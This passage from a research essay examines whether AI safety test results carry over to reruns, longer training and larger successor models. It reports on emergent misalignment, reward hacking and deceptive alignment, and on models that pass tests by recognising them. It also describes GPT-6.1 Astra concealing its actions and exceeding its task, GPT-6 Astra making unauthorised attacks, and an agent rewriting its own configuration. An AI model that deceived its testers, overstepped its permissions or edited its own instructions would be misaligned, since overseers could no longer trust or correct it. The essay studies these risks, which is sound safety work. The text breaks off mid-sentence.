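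The general claim can hold for a rerun even if the exact direction doesn't. If a rerun learned the same function with its internal units in a different order, a monitor that reads one particular unit would stop working, even though the network still produced refusals in the same way. The researcher would have to repeat the search for the direction in the new network or translate between the two networks. Chang and colleagues cite work that transferred refusal from one network design to another with a rotation, and between two model sizes with a learned mapping. Those results make a translation between reruns plausible, but someone would have to fit and test it for each new run.

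The maze agents show that the mechanism itself can differ between runs. Two agents might both find the yellow line in every training maze, one by looking for red and the other by looking for green. An explanation of the first agent would be wrong about the second, and translating between their units would not fix it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that a claim about what causes a model's behaviour may hold for one checkpoint and fail after retraining with a new seed.

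Emergent misalignment has been hard to explain even within a single run. *An Emergent Mirage* tracked changes in the weights during fine-tuning and found that they did not reliably coincide with changes in the model's alignment.

### How many runs would a tester need?

Suppose a share *p* of all possible reruns of a recipe would fail a safety test. The chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* do pass, we can be 95% confident that *p* is no larger than the value that makes this chance equal to 5%, which is

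*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Independent runs, all of which pass | 95% upper bound on the share of runs that fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One passing run is weak evidence about how often reruns would fail. The POET and Darwin Gödel Machine papers used three runs to check their results, but even three passes can't rule out failure in most reruns. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects one run in 512, a tester would need 1,533 runs.

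The calculation also assumes that the test always detects a failing model. If it detects only a share *d* of them, the bound in the table applies to *pd*, so it must be divided by *d* to give the bound on *p*, the share of failing runs. For example, if the test catches half of all failing models, ten passes only limit *p* to 52%.

More test episodes can't substitute for more runs. Suppose a tester collects *m* answers from each of *R* runs to estimate a recipe's average failure rate. The variance of the estimate is

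σ²/*R* + τ²/(*Rm*),

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and τ is the standard deviation of single answers from one model. A larger *m* shrinks only the second term.

If σ is 3.44 percentage points, as it was for Chang and colleagues' models, and τ is 50 points, which is right for a failure rate near one half, then 1,000 answers from one run give a standard error of 3.8 points. Collecting 100,000 answers from that run reduces the error only to 3.4 points, while spreading the original 1,000 over ten runs reduces it to 1.9.

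The runs also have to be independent. Ten rounds of safety training that each start from the same pretrained model share one pretraining run, so if they all pass, the bound covers only further rounds on that model. It doesn't cover a new pretraining run, even with the same data and seed.

The same problem would arise in open-ended systems that use a language model to write every variant. Ten reruns of the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same underlying model could produce ten different histories of improvements and still share whatever weaknesses that model acquired in pretraining. Separate histories might also add differences that Chang and colleagues' experiment could not show, because all its runs of a given recipe saw the same text. Reruns of an open-ended system would presumably vary in their triggers at least as much as those runs did, unless the system kept finding the triggers and training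 against them. Nobody has measured this for jailbreaks or learned goals. Measuring it would require new runs from the first round, including some with a separately pretrained language model.

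## Does a safety finding hold for a longer run or a larger successor?

Developers rarely repeat a run exactly. More often they build a successor by running the same or a similar recipe for longer, with more compute or with a larger model. "Scaling up" can mean at least three changes, and each affects a safety finding differently. A longer run continues past the point that the testers examined. A wider search has more agents or tasks at once. A larger model gives each agent more weights. Real successors usually combine several of these changes, and often use new data and training methods too.

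### A longer run

Lenski's bacteria offer a good test of whether the early part of a run predicts the later part, because conditions in the flasks have stayed much the same for decades. In 2013, Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the bacteria's average fitness over 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the formulas, where *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations:

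- Hyperbolic curve: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)
- Power law: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950

Both curves rise more and more slowly, but only the hyperbolic curve has a ceiling, at a fitness of about 1.70. Under the power law, each doubling of generations late in the run multiplies fitness by about 2^0.095, or 1.07. When Wiser's team fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the hyperbolic curve's predictions were consistently too low.

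Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on new data from more than 1,100 contests between samples from nine populations and a strain from generation 40,000. Wiser's team had fitted the curves without data from generations 50,000 to 60,000. Over that period, fitness rose by 2.7% on average, compared with 1.7% predicted by the power law and 0.5% by the hyperbolic curve. The trend in a selected property therefore continued roughly as the power law predicted, though the prediction was a little low this time.

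A curve can fit fitness data well without showing why fitness rises as it does. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve does little to distinguish between explanations, including some in which mutations don't directly change each other's effects on fitness. Someone who extrapolates such a curve therefore has little idea what would make the extrapolation fail.

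Nobody could have predicted from average fitness over the first 20,000 generations that one population would start eating citrate 11,500 generations later. Citrate use also interfered with the standard fitness test, which no longer worked on that population or two others, so Lenski and colleagues had to leave all three out. The fitness trend therefore covers only the populations they could still measure with that test, and it omits the one that had changed most.

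Something similar happens when language models are fine-tuned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* trained models to write insecure code over 40 steps, and seven of the runs ended with broad misalignment. It compared saved checkpoints with models fine-tuned on secure code to find when the misalignment began. The last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 8 in two of the seven runs and as late as step 36 in another, so all seven would probably have passed a test at step 8. In one of the two runs where step 8 was the last such checkpoint, the model had already learned 93% of the task by then. Progress on the task gave almost no warning of misalignment, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between the two.

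No fixed length of training is safe either. When the same models were trained to give reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average less than halfway through training. The advice closely resembled the behaviour that the misalignment test measured, so learning the task was nearly the same as failing the test.

Developers can also look for early signs of a specific failure. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a model that uses measurements taken during training to predict reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Given one case that leads to reward hacking and one that doesn't, the model ranks them correctly 82% of the time. This would be a useful warning, but only for a failure that someone has already defined and observed. A biologist in 1990 could have watched for faster growth on glucose but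 would have had little reason to watch for growth on citrate.

### A wider search

A search with more agents can be more repeatable, but only up to a point. In *Predictability of evolution depends nonmonotonically on population size*, Szendro, Franke and colleagues (2013) simulated evolution in populations of many sizes, using measurements of how combinations of eight mutations affect the fitness of the fungus *Aspergillus niger*. They measured unpredictability by entropy, −Σ*p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ, where *p*ⱼ is the share of runs with outcome *j*. Entropy is zero if every run has the same outcome, and (with logarithms to base 2) it is 2 if four outcomes are equally common. As populations grew, entropy fell at first, as it would if luck averaged out, and then rose again.

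The explanation depends on how often mutations arise. If a population has *N* members and each new member has a chance µ of acquiring a particular mutation, about *N*µ new copies of that mutation appear per generation. A particular pair of mutations arises together about *N*µ² times per generation. In the table, µ is one in a million.

| Population size | New copies of one mutation per generation | New copies of one pair per generation | What usually spreads |
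|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | Whichever useful mutation happens to arrive first |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.0001 | The best single mutation |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 | Sometimes a pair that is better than any single mutation |

In the small population, a useful mutation appears about once in 100 generations and can spread before a better one appears, so different runs take different paths. In the middle-sized population, all the useful single mutations are present at once and compete. The best one tends to win, and it is the same one in every run. In the largest population, useful pairs of mutations also compete. They arise at unpredictable times, and there are more possible pairs than single mutations, since eight mutations can form 28 pairs. *Optimal population size allows maximum predictability of evolution* (2013) attributes the renewed fall in predictability to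 this larger number of useful combinations.

Pairs of mutations matter most when one of the two is harmful by itself. Ochs and Desai (2014), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modelled populations that could evolve through either an immediately useful mutation or a harmful one that opens the way to something better. In small populations, the harmful mutation sometimes spreads because chance can outweigh weak selection. Very large populations contain a few harmful mutants at almost any time, and one of them may acquire the second mutation before it dies out. Middle-sized populations are the most likely to evolve through the immediately useful mutation, even if it leads to a dead end. Their runs are repeatable, but every run may therefore miss the same better solution. Handel and Rozen (2009), in *The impact of population size on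 the evolution of asexual microbes*, also found in simulations that large populations often got stuck in this way, while smaller ones could reach higher fitness by less predictable routes.

Experiments support parts of this account. Blundell (2019) tracked yeast lineages with genetic barcodes and found that diversity at first increased predictably, as many lineages with one useful mutation grew side by side. Diversity then crashed when a few very fit double mutants took over, at a time that varied by chance. In *Repeatability of adaptation in experimental populations*, medium and large populations of a single-celled alga adapted repeatably to salt because selection strongly influenced the outcome. But *Population bottleneck has only marginal effect on fitness evolution and its repeatability* found no significant difference in repeatability among worm populations founded by 500, 50 or 5 individuals.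 The worms reproduce sexually, which lets them combine mutations from different lineages, whereas the models assume that a single lineage must acquire them all.

Unlike a population of fungi, POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine keep an archive, so a useful find doesn't have to displace its rivals, and a language model can change several parts of an agent in one step. As a search gets wider, its common finds might still become more repeatable and its rare ones less so, but this need not happen at the same sizes as in fungi. Szendro and colleagues' result also concerns which mutations a population ends up with. According to *Universality and predictability in molecular quantitative genetics* (2013), complex traits can be highly predictable even when the underlying genes are not. A wider search could therefore vary more in its designs while its scores stay consistent.

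### Rare outcomes in a wide search

Suppose an outcome has a 0.3% chance of appearing in each run, which is about how often Ferguson and Lalejini's populations solved their programming task. The chance that it never appears in 100 independent runs is 0.997^100, or 0.74. The chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.997^1,000, or 0.95. A team that finds nothing in 100 runs may therefore well see the outcome in ten times as many, even if the process stays the same.

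However, a search with 1,000 agents differs from 1,000 independent runs because the agents may share a cause that makes them succeed or fail together. For example, suppose the language model behind all the agents has a 30% chance of containing a weakness that gives each agent a 1% chance of the bad outcome. Without the weakness, that chance is zero. The average chance per agent is still 0.3%.

| Number of agents | Chance of at least one bad outcome if agents are independent | Chance if they share the language model |
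|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 26% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 30% |

With a shared model, adding agents can't raise the chance that any of them fails above 30%, because in 70% of cases the model doesn't have the weakness. But in the other 30%, about ten of the 1,000 agents fail instead of the usual three.

Agents can also build on each other's discoveries, which makes some outcomes more likely than they would be in separate runs. Suppose a new ability requires two stepping stones, and each agent has an independent 3% chance of finding either one. A single agent has a 0.09% chance of finding both, so among 100 isolated agents, the chance that at least one gains the ability is about 9%. If the agents share an archive and can combine what they find, different agents can find the two stepping stones, and the chance that both are found is (1 − 0.97^100)², or about 91%. Testing 100 isolated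 runs would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that a shared search of the same size produces the ability.

If the rare agent scores well, the system copies it, and its traits may dominate the final product, as citrate use did in its flask. If its unusual trait doesn't affect the score, it may remain one agent among 1,000, and a tester who examines ten agents at random has a 1% chance of including it.

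A related method predicts how often a single model will do something harmful once it has many users. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work that extrapolates from tests to as many as a thousand times more queries. This helps predict rare answers from an existing model, but its successor may have a different pattern of rare answers.

### A larger model

Developers routinely use small models to predict large ones. For instance, they compare mixtures of training data on small models and use the best mixture for the large one. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes the practice as ubiquitous but not always reliable, because on some benchmarks models do no better than chance until they have had a great deal of training compute. Loss is much more regular. Training selects directly for low loss, as evolution selects directly for fitness in bacteria. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) summarises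 the finding that loss falls approximately in proportion to *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of weights and α is a constant.

Some safety measurements may follow similar laws. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how the effort *B* needed to fix a problem grows with model size *N*, using the formula *B* = *aN*^α. One analysis used public data on text classifiers with between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion weights, which other researchers had trained to resist attacks by repeatedly attacking them and training them on the results. For spam detection, the compute needed to bring the attacks' success rate below 10% grew as *N*^0.60, so doubling the model's size multiplied it by about 1.5. Pretraining compute doubled, so the defence took a smaller share of total compute as models grew.

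Canale then fitted the law to all but the largest classifier, whose actual cost fell within the predicted range. Arguments from small models need this kind of check, but this one is modest because there were only two runs of each size, smaller models went through more rounds of training, and a spam filter is very different from a general assistant.

Extrapolation can also be systematically wrong. Suppose the total effort combines two problems and equals 10*N*^0.5 + 0.1*N*^1.5, with *N* in some convenient unit. It is 10.1 at *N* = 1 and 34.8 at *N* = 10, which looks like a power law with an exponent of 0.54. Extending that law to *N* = 1,000 gives about 413, but the true figure is about 3,480, because the faster-growing problem was too small to notice at first and now accounts for most of the total. Canale proves that, for a sum of power laws like this, an exponent estimated from small models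 is always too low for larger ones.

Published trends in safety with model size conflict, even for a single type of risk. Canale's survey of jailbreak research includes findings that larger models can be jailbroken with fewer examples in the prompt, that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, and that size made no difference within model families. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the share of unsafe answers from Google's Gemma-3 models was 6.2% at 1 billion weights, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The largest model often gave an ethical warning and then the harmful content in full. With one model of each size, part of the difference in unsafe answers could be luck.

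A change in competence can easily look like a change in safety. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested how well 18 open models planned tasks for robots. Larger models produced more plans that were both workable and safe, but the measure of safety intention stayed between 38% and 57% across models of all sizes. The overall safety rate is roughly the share of workable plans multiplied by this measure. If workable plans rise from 40% to 90% while safety intention stays at 50%, the safety rate rises from 20% to 45%.

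Some failures hardly appear in small models. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own output, adding the word "Excellent" as a cue. Misalignment did not increase in the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion weights, but it increased by steadily larger amounts as model size rose to 32 billion. Emergent misalignment from insecure code follows a similar pattern. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the two open models that showed it with both seeds had 235 billion and 671 billion weights, and the correlation between size and severity was 0.67. Testing only models with 8 billion weights would have revealed almost nothing.

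But size was not the whole explanation. The models came from different families, and the untuned version of the 671-billion-weight model became significantly misaligned with only one of its two seeds. Three models in all gave a positive result with one seed and not the other. Testing more seeds can change an apparent size trend. Canale estimated how quickly the effort to correct sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) grows with model size, and his estimate fell from 0.89 to 0.83 when he added two seeds for the largest model. The differences between pretraining runs also show no sign so far of shrinking with size. Chang and colleagues found similar gaps in jailbreak vulnerability at all three sizes they tested.

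Even a real size trend may not last into the next generation of models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, where a higher score means more sycophancy. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. The larger model was therefore more sycophantic in generation 2.5 but less so in 3.0, presumably because Google had changed more than the size.

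Another approach is to predict failures before training the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) provides a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure. The forecaster predicts the result from the training data, the model to be trained and the evaluation method. Leading language models are not naturally good at this. If forecasts improved, developers could change the data before creating a misaligned model. But the forecaster doesn't know the random seed, so where the seed decides the outcome, even a perfect forecaster could give only a probability.

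### Arguing from a predecessor

Developers have a reason to reuse old results, because thorough testing takes time. They can argue that the predecessor passed a full set of tests, that the successor has much the same design and training, and that a shorter set of tests shows no large change, so the predecessor's other results should apply to the successor too.

Chang and colleagues' jailbreak results suggest that this reasoning is fairly strong if the successor starts from the predecessor's saved weights and receives only a little more training, but much weaker after a new pretraining run. It also assumes the shorter tests will detect any important change, but they mostly cover failures the developer already knows about. If the successor is more capable, the old result may not carry over, because it may have depended on what the predecessor couldn't do. For example, if a model never breaks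 into a system because it lacks the skill, that is no evidence about whether a more skilled model would.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem, although neither is known to come from open-ended search. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company dropped that plan in late September after internal tests. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

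OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra was therefore a poor guide to whether GPT-6.1 Astra would meet the company's standard, although the type of failure was partly predictable. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model attacked software suppliers without authorisation in 29.2% of simulations, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In some cases, GPT-6 Astra recognised that an action was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. These results gave reason to expect that GPT-6.1 Astra would also have trouble staying within its limits, but not to predict how much.

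The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the models may have behaved differently because they recognised the simulation. GPT-5.5 also faced a smaller set of tests. If that set had contained 30 simulations, for example, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, so GPT-5.5 might not have differed from GPT-5.6 Sol. The later rise to 29.2% is harder to dismiss, but with one model at each step, we can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the particular run.

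Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model, though worse in some respects, had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. According to Jain, OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and avoiding unauthorised actions. If training rewards finished tasks, it may favour agents that don't stop to ask for permission, even though nobody chose to reward that. This side effect could recur in every run and grow as training continues, much as larger cells evolved in all twelve of Lenski's populations. A developer could then predict its direction from what the training rewards, but would still have to measure its size in each new model.

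OpenAI expects to use the shelved model's base for further reinforcement learning and new models in the GPT-6 series, and plans to investigate the root causes of the problems, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). What it finds will affect how far the old tests apply. If the problems arose in the last stage of training, a new round with different rewards could remove them. If they come from the base model, each successor built on it may start with the same tendency, and passing the familiar tests after further training would not be enough to show that the tendency was gone.

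## Is training safer if it always ends in the same place?

A tester who examines a model partway through a run has to worry that the model may change before training ends and that the next run may turn out differently. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger treat consistency over time and consistency between runs as separate properties.

They contrast two extreme cases. With high path dependence, a network keeps the circuits it learns early, and different runs learn different ones. Testing a run halfway through then gives a good idea of how that run will end, but not of how others will. With low path dependence, all runs end alike, but training may destroy and replace whole circuits on the way, so a halfway test can mislead.

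Hebbar and Hubinger illustrate this with lettered components. Suppose a network first learns either A or B. A leads to C, B leads to D, and no network can have both C and D. If C makes the model accept correction and D makes it deceptive, a tester who finds C late in training can expect it to last. In another of their diagrams, a component E appears near the end of training and destroys whichever of C or D the network has. Every run then ends with E, so finding C earlier doesn't help the tester predict how the final model will behave. They speculate that E might be a general problem-solving circuit that displaces many specialised ones because it handles more cases with fewer weights.

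Something like E occurs in small networks. In "grokking", a network trained on an arithmetic task goes for a very long time without finding a general solution, then settles on an exact algorithm, whatever it was doing before.

Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether the two kinds of consistency tend to exclude each other. The two can evidently occur together, since examples of all four combinations are easy to find.

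| | Other runs end the same way | Other runs end differently |
|---|---|---|
| The middle of a run predicts its end | Average fitness in Lenski's bacteria | The share of red balls in a Pólya urn |
| The middle doesn't predict the end | Grokking | Citrate use in one of Lenski's twelve populations |

Agreement between runs is therefore no evidence that a model has stopped changing. In ordinary training, a developer can stop before E arrives, or wait and test the finished model. An open-ended search never produces a finished model to test. If each round had a 2% chance of replacing the component that makes an agent accept correction, that component would have a 13% chance of surviving 100 rounds (0.98^100).

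### Deceptive alignment in both cases

A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training as a strategy for pursuing a different goal later. A model that shares its designers' aims would behave the same way in training, so the outcome depends on which of the two training tends to produce. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that training tends to produce the deceptive model whether path dependence is high or low.

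He assumes training so varied that a model can score well only if it fully understands what its designers want. For the case of high path dependence, he then traces the route the model is likely to take. Early on, the model acquires rough goals that happen to work. In one experiment, an agent meant to collect a coin learned to run right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Training could improve such a goal in three ways.

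Training could perfect the model's goal before the model learns that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because each further improvement to the goal adds less reward than the last, and training will be improving the model's knowledge of the world at the same time. Training could instead redirect the model to pursue whatever its designers want. That requires specifying exactly whose wishes count, and every slight error reduces reward. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, usually but not always its mother.

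The third way is to keep the rough goal and make it long-term. A model that wants to run to the right forever, and knows it is in training, will work out that it should do what its designers want for now. It immediately uses everything it knows about their wishes to score well. Hubinger considers this the shortest route.

If path dependence is low, the route training takes doesn't matter, so Hubinger asks which kind of model is simplest. A model that shares its designers' aims has to encode them, and they may be complicated. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and work out what its designers want as it runs. This takes extra computation, so a preference for fast models would count against deception. Hubinger doubts this would help much, because the smallest networks that fit their training data tend to do badly on new data.

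Hubinger argues that once a model is deceptive, its score no longer depends on its goal, so training does not correct that goal. If so, reruns with high path dependence could all behave perfectly in training while pursuing different hidden goals, because training would select for the behaviour but not the goal. With low path dependence, the runs might share the same simple hidden goal. In either case, comparing their behaviour in training would reveal nothing about their hidden goals.

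Hubinger gave rough probabilities, which he asked readers not to take too seriously. He put the chance of deceptive models at about 80% if transformative AI first comes from reinforcement learning in complex environments, and about 30% if it first comes from language modelling.

### The main objections

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the argument that deception is likely because so many different goals would lead to it. They point out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalise. One network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though the functions that fit those examples and fail on most other problems vastly outnumber the ones that add correctly. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

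Commenters on the essay reply that one should count settings of the weights instead of functions. Suppose a model consists of 100 bits, and one behaviour requires 10 of them to have particular values while another requires 50. Then 2^90 models have the first behaviour and 2^50 have the second, so the simpler behaviour is far more common. With this way of counting, the argument no longer predicts that networks fail to generalise.

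This reply repairs the argument's logic, but the conclusion now depends on which goals are simple for a neural network, and neither side has measured that. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming is Belrose and Pope's main target, complains that discussions of simplicity are "often problematically vague".

The coin experiment gives the critics some support. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent seek the coin, even though countless stranger goals would also have fitted those episodes. But that agent was far too simple to scheme, so the experiment doesn't show what a more capable one would do.

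In *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment* (2023), David Wheaton objects that the likelihood of deception depends heavily on which of several abilities develops first. In a longer essay, he concludes that deception is very unlikely if a model understands what its designers want before it has strong goals of its own, because training can then attach its goals directly to that understanding. Language models plausibly develop in this order, since pretraining teaches them a lot about human wishes before anyone trains them to act. Wheaton's objection holds only if path dependence is fairly high, because otherwise the order would make no difference to the result. It is also easier to test than claims about simplicity, since researchers can examine saved checkpoints to see which ability came first.

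### What repeatable training would buy

Suppose a training recipe has a 10% chance of producing a dangerous flaw, and ten developers each run it once. If training is perfectly repeatable, there is a 10% chance that all ten models have the flaw, and otherwise none does. If the runs vary independently, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that at least one model has the flaw, but almost no chance that all ten do. Repeatable training is therefore safer if a single flawed model could cause a catastrophe, while variable training is safer if the world can cope with one flawed model but not with ten failing the same way at once.

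Hebbar and Hubinger argue that if path dependence is high, a laboratory copying another's safe training recipe may have to reproduce every detail to get a safe model. The danger is smaller if copying mistakes also damage the model's abilities, because the laboratory would then notice them.

Repeatability also makes failures more informative. A developer who finds a flaw knows that a rerun won't remove it, so the training setup has to change, and one new run is enough to check the fix. If training varies between runs, the flaw may be missing from the second run by chance.

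A developer who deploys the exact weights that passed the test doesn't need other training runs to match them. Variation between runs then matters mainly for the next model. But if a system keeps searching after deployment, variation also matters for the deployed system, because people end up using agents that testers didn't examine.

In return, variable training gives developers influence over the result. If early circuits persist, a developer can inspect a model early in training and correct it before it is capable of deception. Hubinger sees this as one of the best uses of tools for looking inside networks, because at that stage the model isn't trying to hide anything. But Hebbar and Hubinger describe a case with a few stable end states, in which a weak correction fades as training continues and only a strong one moves the model to a different end state, where it stays. They also warn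 that early corrections might produce only "shallow patches" that later training erases.

Developers may be able to steer training even if its results barely vary between seeds. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post described a small network that trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights and then without it. Its boundary between two categories differed from that of a network that never had the penalty, and the difference lasted at least 5,000 steps. Selecting an outcome that random seeds produce once in 10^15 runs takes only about 50 bits of information (log₂ 10^15), which a simple deliberate change can supply. Another commenter accepted this but would not call it path dependence, because the path makes no practical difference in runs where nobody intervenes.

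### Choosing the run that passes

If runs vary, the obvious strategy is to train several models and keep the one that passes the safety tests. This works well against flaws that the tests can detect, but it also favours any model that passes for the wrong reason.

Luck is one such reason. Suppose every run of a training recipe produces a flawed model, and the tests miss the flaw 5% of the time. A team that makes 20 runs has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one model that passes. Hubinger mentions research showing that machine-learning teams can do the same with ordinary results, by repeating a training run and publishing the best one. The remedy is a second set of tests that plays no part in choosing the model. If those tests also miss the flaw 5% of the time, independently of the first, the lucky model will fail them 95% of the time. Anyone judging the result also needs to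 know how many runs the team made.

New tests don't help against a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose that of 1,000 runs, 900 have obvious flaws, 90 are sound and 10 have a hidden flaw of this kind. If the tests reject exactly those 900, a model chosen from the rest has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, compared with 1% for a run picked at random. Selecting by tests is still worthwhile, because it reduces the chance of a flawed model from 91% to 10%. But more runs won't reduce it further, since sound models and models with hidden flaws will still pass in the same proportion.

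A stricter standard can even make matters worse, because a model that is trying to pass may make fewer mistakes than a sound one. Suppose that 90 models are sound and 10 have a hidden flaw, and that 5% of the sound models and half of the flawed ones get a perfect score. On average, 4.5 sound models and 5 flawed ones will get one, so a team that insists on a perfect score has a 53% chance of choosing a flawed model. These figures are invented, but Hubinger argues that a deceptive model gets the best score its understanding allows, because it uses everything it knows about what the designers want.

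Training a model against a test it failed is riskier than discarding the model. Hubinger expects a deceptive model would learn to be more careful about when it misbehaves, because that is a smaller change than acquiring new aims. If the developer starts a fresh run instead, the new model has not been trained against the test that caught the old one.

Choosing one run out of *N* also provides only limited selection, at most log₂ *N* bits, which is about 3 for ten runs and 10 for a thousand. Hubinger also measures the problem in bits. If training is about 1,000 times as likely to produce a deceptive model as a sound one, developers need about 10 bits of selection to make up the difference. A choice among 1,000 runs could provide that, but only if developers can use their tests to identify the sound run. If the gap were 10,000 bits, no feasible number of runs would be enough.

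Selection within an open-ended search is much stronger than selection among finished runs, because offspring inherit whatever let their parents pass the safety test. Suppose a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine admitted only the safer-looking half of its new agents to the archive. Each round would supply up to one bit of selection, so 80 rounds could supply up to 80 bits. If the test had a loophole, agents that exploit it would be far more likely to emerge from this search than to be picked from a few finished runs. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping some safety tests out of the search and using them only to decide whether to stop it.

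### Feedback from a model's own behaviour

Hebbar and Hubinger write about high and low path dependence as two possible worlds. A commenter on their post objected that some training processes probably depend heavily on the path and others don't, so developers should treat path dependence as something they can change. Grokking supports the commenter's view. According to Hubinger, the late replacement in his example happened only with weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the network's weights during training.

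Another commenter expected the path dependence that matters for safety to come mainly from models influencing their own training data. Reinforcement learning has this feedback by default, while the usual pretraining of language models doesn't. The difference in spread between reinforcement learning and supervised learning in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments fits this expectation. The commenter added that language models could develop the same feedback if they learn from their own written reasoning.

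On this view, open-ended search should be especially sensitive to its path, because an agent's behaviour can affect its next tasks and rivals as well as its data. Self-modifying agents can also change their own instructions. In the conference version of their position paper on open-ended agents, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) cite a report that an AI agent called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and that people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

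But feedback can also make runs more alike. A Pólya urn reinforces early luck, but if each drawn ball went back with one of the opposite colour, the urn would correct it, and the share of red would approach one half in every run. A task generator resembles the Pólya urn if it gives an agent more of what it already does well, and the modified urn if it gives it more of what it does badly.

Designers can choose between these kinds of feedback for each property separately. They could leave an agent's problem-solving style to chance but have the generator search for situations in which the agent exceeds its permissions, much as the high-regret mazes exposed a mouse that ignored the cheese. The earlier danger then returns, because agents could learn to avoid only the violations that the generator can detect.

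### Forking a search to see how far it diverges

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a basic tension between creativity and control in open-ended search. They distinguish what the designers hope for, what the algorithm rewards, and the goals the resulting agents have. In directed search, the reward usually expresses the designers' hope directly, but in open-ended search it is only a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. The designers therefore shape the result indirectly, more as regulators shape an economy than as engineers specify a product.

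To illustrate the tension, they imagine two societies trying to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. The first may also invent terrible weapons, and the second may invent very little. Nobody knows how to design a system that gets most of the benefits with the least risk.

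Ecoffet and colleagues cite Gould's argument that human-level intelligence would probably not arise again if evolution were replayed. If he is right, knowing the conditions of an open-ended search may not be enough to predict its important products. They consider the biological evidence too mixed for a firm conclusion, and think that open-ended systems might have high-level regularities that designers could exploit. They also extend the question to morality, asking how inevitable it was that evolution would produce agents with values like ours. If there are objective moral truths, capable agents from separate runs may be more likely to reason their way to the same values.

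People's deliberate attempts to intervene in evolution have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations, which suggests that people can sometimes reshape the products of an open-ended process after it has produced them. But the cane toads that people released in Australia badly harmed native wildlife and failed to control the beetles that were damaging sugar cane.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how much a search's outcome depends on chance. Researchers would run a search for a fixed time, fork it into several copies with different random seeds, and see how far the copies diverge. This is a replay experiment, except that the researchers needn't choose an outcome in advance.

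To test safety, the researchers would give every fork the same tests as the saved agent it came from. They would need to record both how much the forks differ from each other and how much they have all changed from the saved agent. If all ten forks lost the tendency to accept correction, they would match each other, but the saved agent's test results would not have predicted their behavior. A component like E would produce this result. The researchers would also need to fork several independent searches, because copies of a single search share its early accidents.

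Running ten forks one after another from the midpoint of the Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week run would take about ten weeks, which is long but not unreasonable. Ten complete reruns would take twenty weeks.

When Ecoffet and colleagues wrote in 2020, studies of contingency in evolutionary algorithms had not covered safety or recent open-ended systems. Chang and colleagues have since done a very similar study with ordinary language models. They forked one pretraining run into twins and found that vulnerability to jailbreaks differed far less between twins than between separate runs. The teams that repeated runs of POET, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Core War system compared skills, accuracy, code or battle results, so those comparisons don't show whether safety properties repeat.

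### Does unpredictable mean unrepeatable?

Sheth and colleagues argue that unpredictability is built into open-ended AI. They define the risk of a future product *A*, as an observer sees it at time *t*, as

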